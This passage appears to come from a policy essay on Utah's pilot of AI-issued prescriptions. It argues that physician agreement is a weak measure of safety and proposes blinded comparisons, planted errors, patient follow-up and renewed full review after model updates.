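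However, agreement between the AI and physicians is a doubtful measure. If physicians see the AI's decision before giving their own, agreement will be high both when the AI is right and when they have stopped checking. The Doctronic agreement's other required measurements include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). Those measure convenience, and a patient may be satisfied with a fast renewal even if the drug is wrong.

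Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the state should know how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewers notice. For a random share of patients, physicians could choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, and a second physician could settle any disagreement. The state could also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. It should set the acceptable error rate beforehand, based on how well doctors do in ordinary care, since they also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Severity matters as much as frequency, because the patient may already have used the treatment by the time a physician reviews it. Any mistake must be one that the physician can still correct then.

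Moving to weekly samples requires different evidence, because some errors show up only later. The state could follow patients for several weeks to learn who had a bad reaction, who needed a different treatment and whose rash turned out not to be acne. It would also need to know how the system handles unusual patients, since 500 cases can include very few of them. Sampling should then concentrate on those patients.

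Weekly samples are also slow to reveal a sudden change. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%. A perfect checker would have a 64% chance of finding at least one error each week, but one who catches 30% of errors would have only a 26% chance. That physician would need almost four weeks on average to find the first error, and by then the system would have issued nearly 40 wrong prescriptions. Even then, the physician might not recognize a single error as part of a pattern. So the pilot should return to full review for a while whenever there is a new model version or a new drug on the list, without waiting for a sample to reveal a problem.

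Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla's parent company, bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. This gives the company a reason to look for errors even after physicians have mostly stopped, whereas when a doctor skips a check, the harm usually falls on the patient.

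The agreement also expires after 12 months unless the parties extend it. Facilities kept CAD because stopping would have required a decision, and the expiry date prevents Utah's agreement from continuing by default in the same way. The date may not be enough to make the state examine the results closely. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had already added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy by October, and in its slides, the state asks for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. If Utah renews these agreements without comparing the AI's decisions with independent ones, it will repeat what happened with CAD despite the expiry date.
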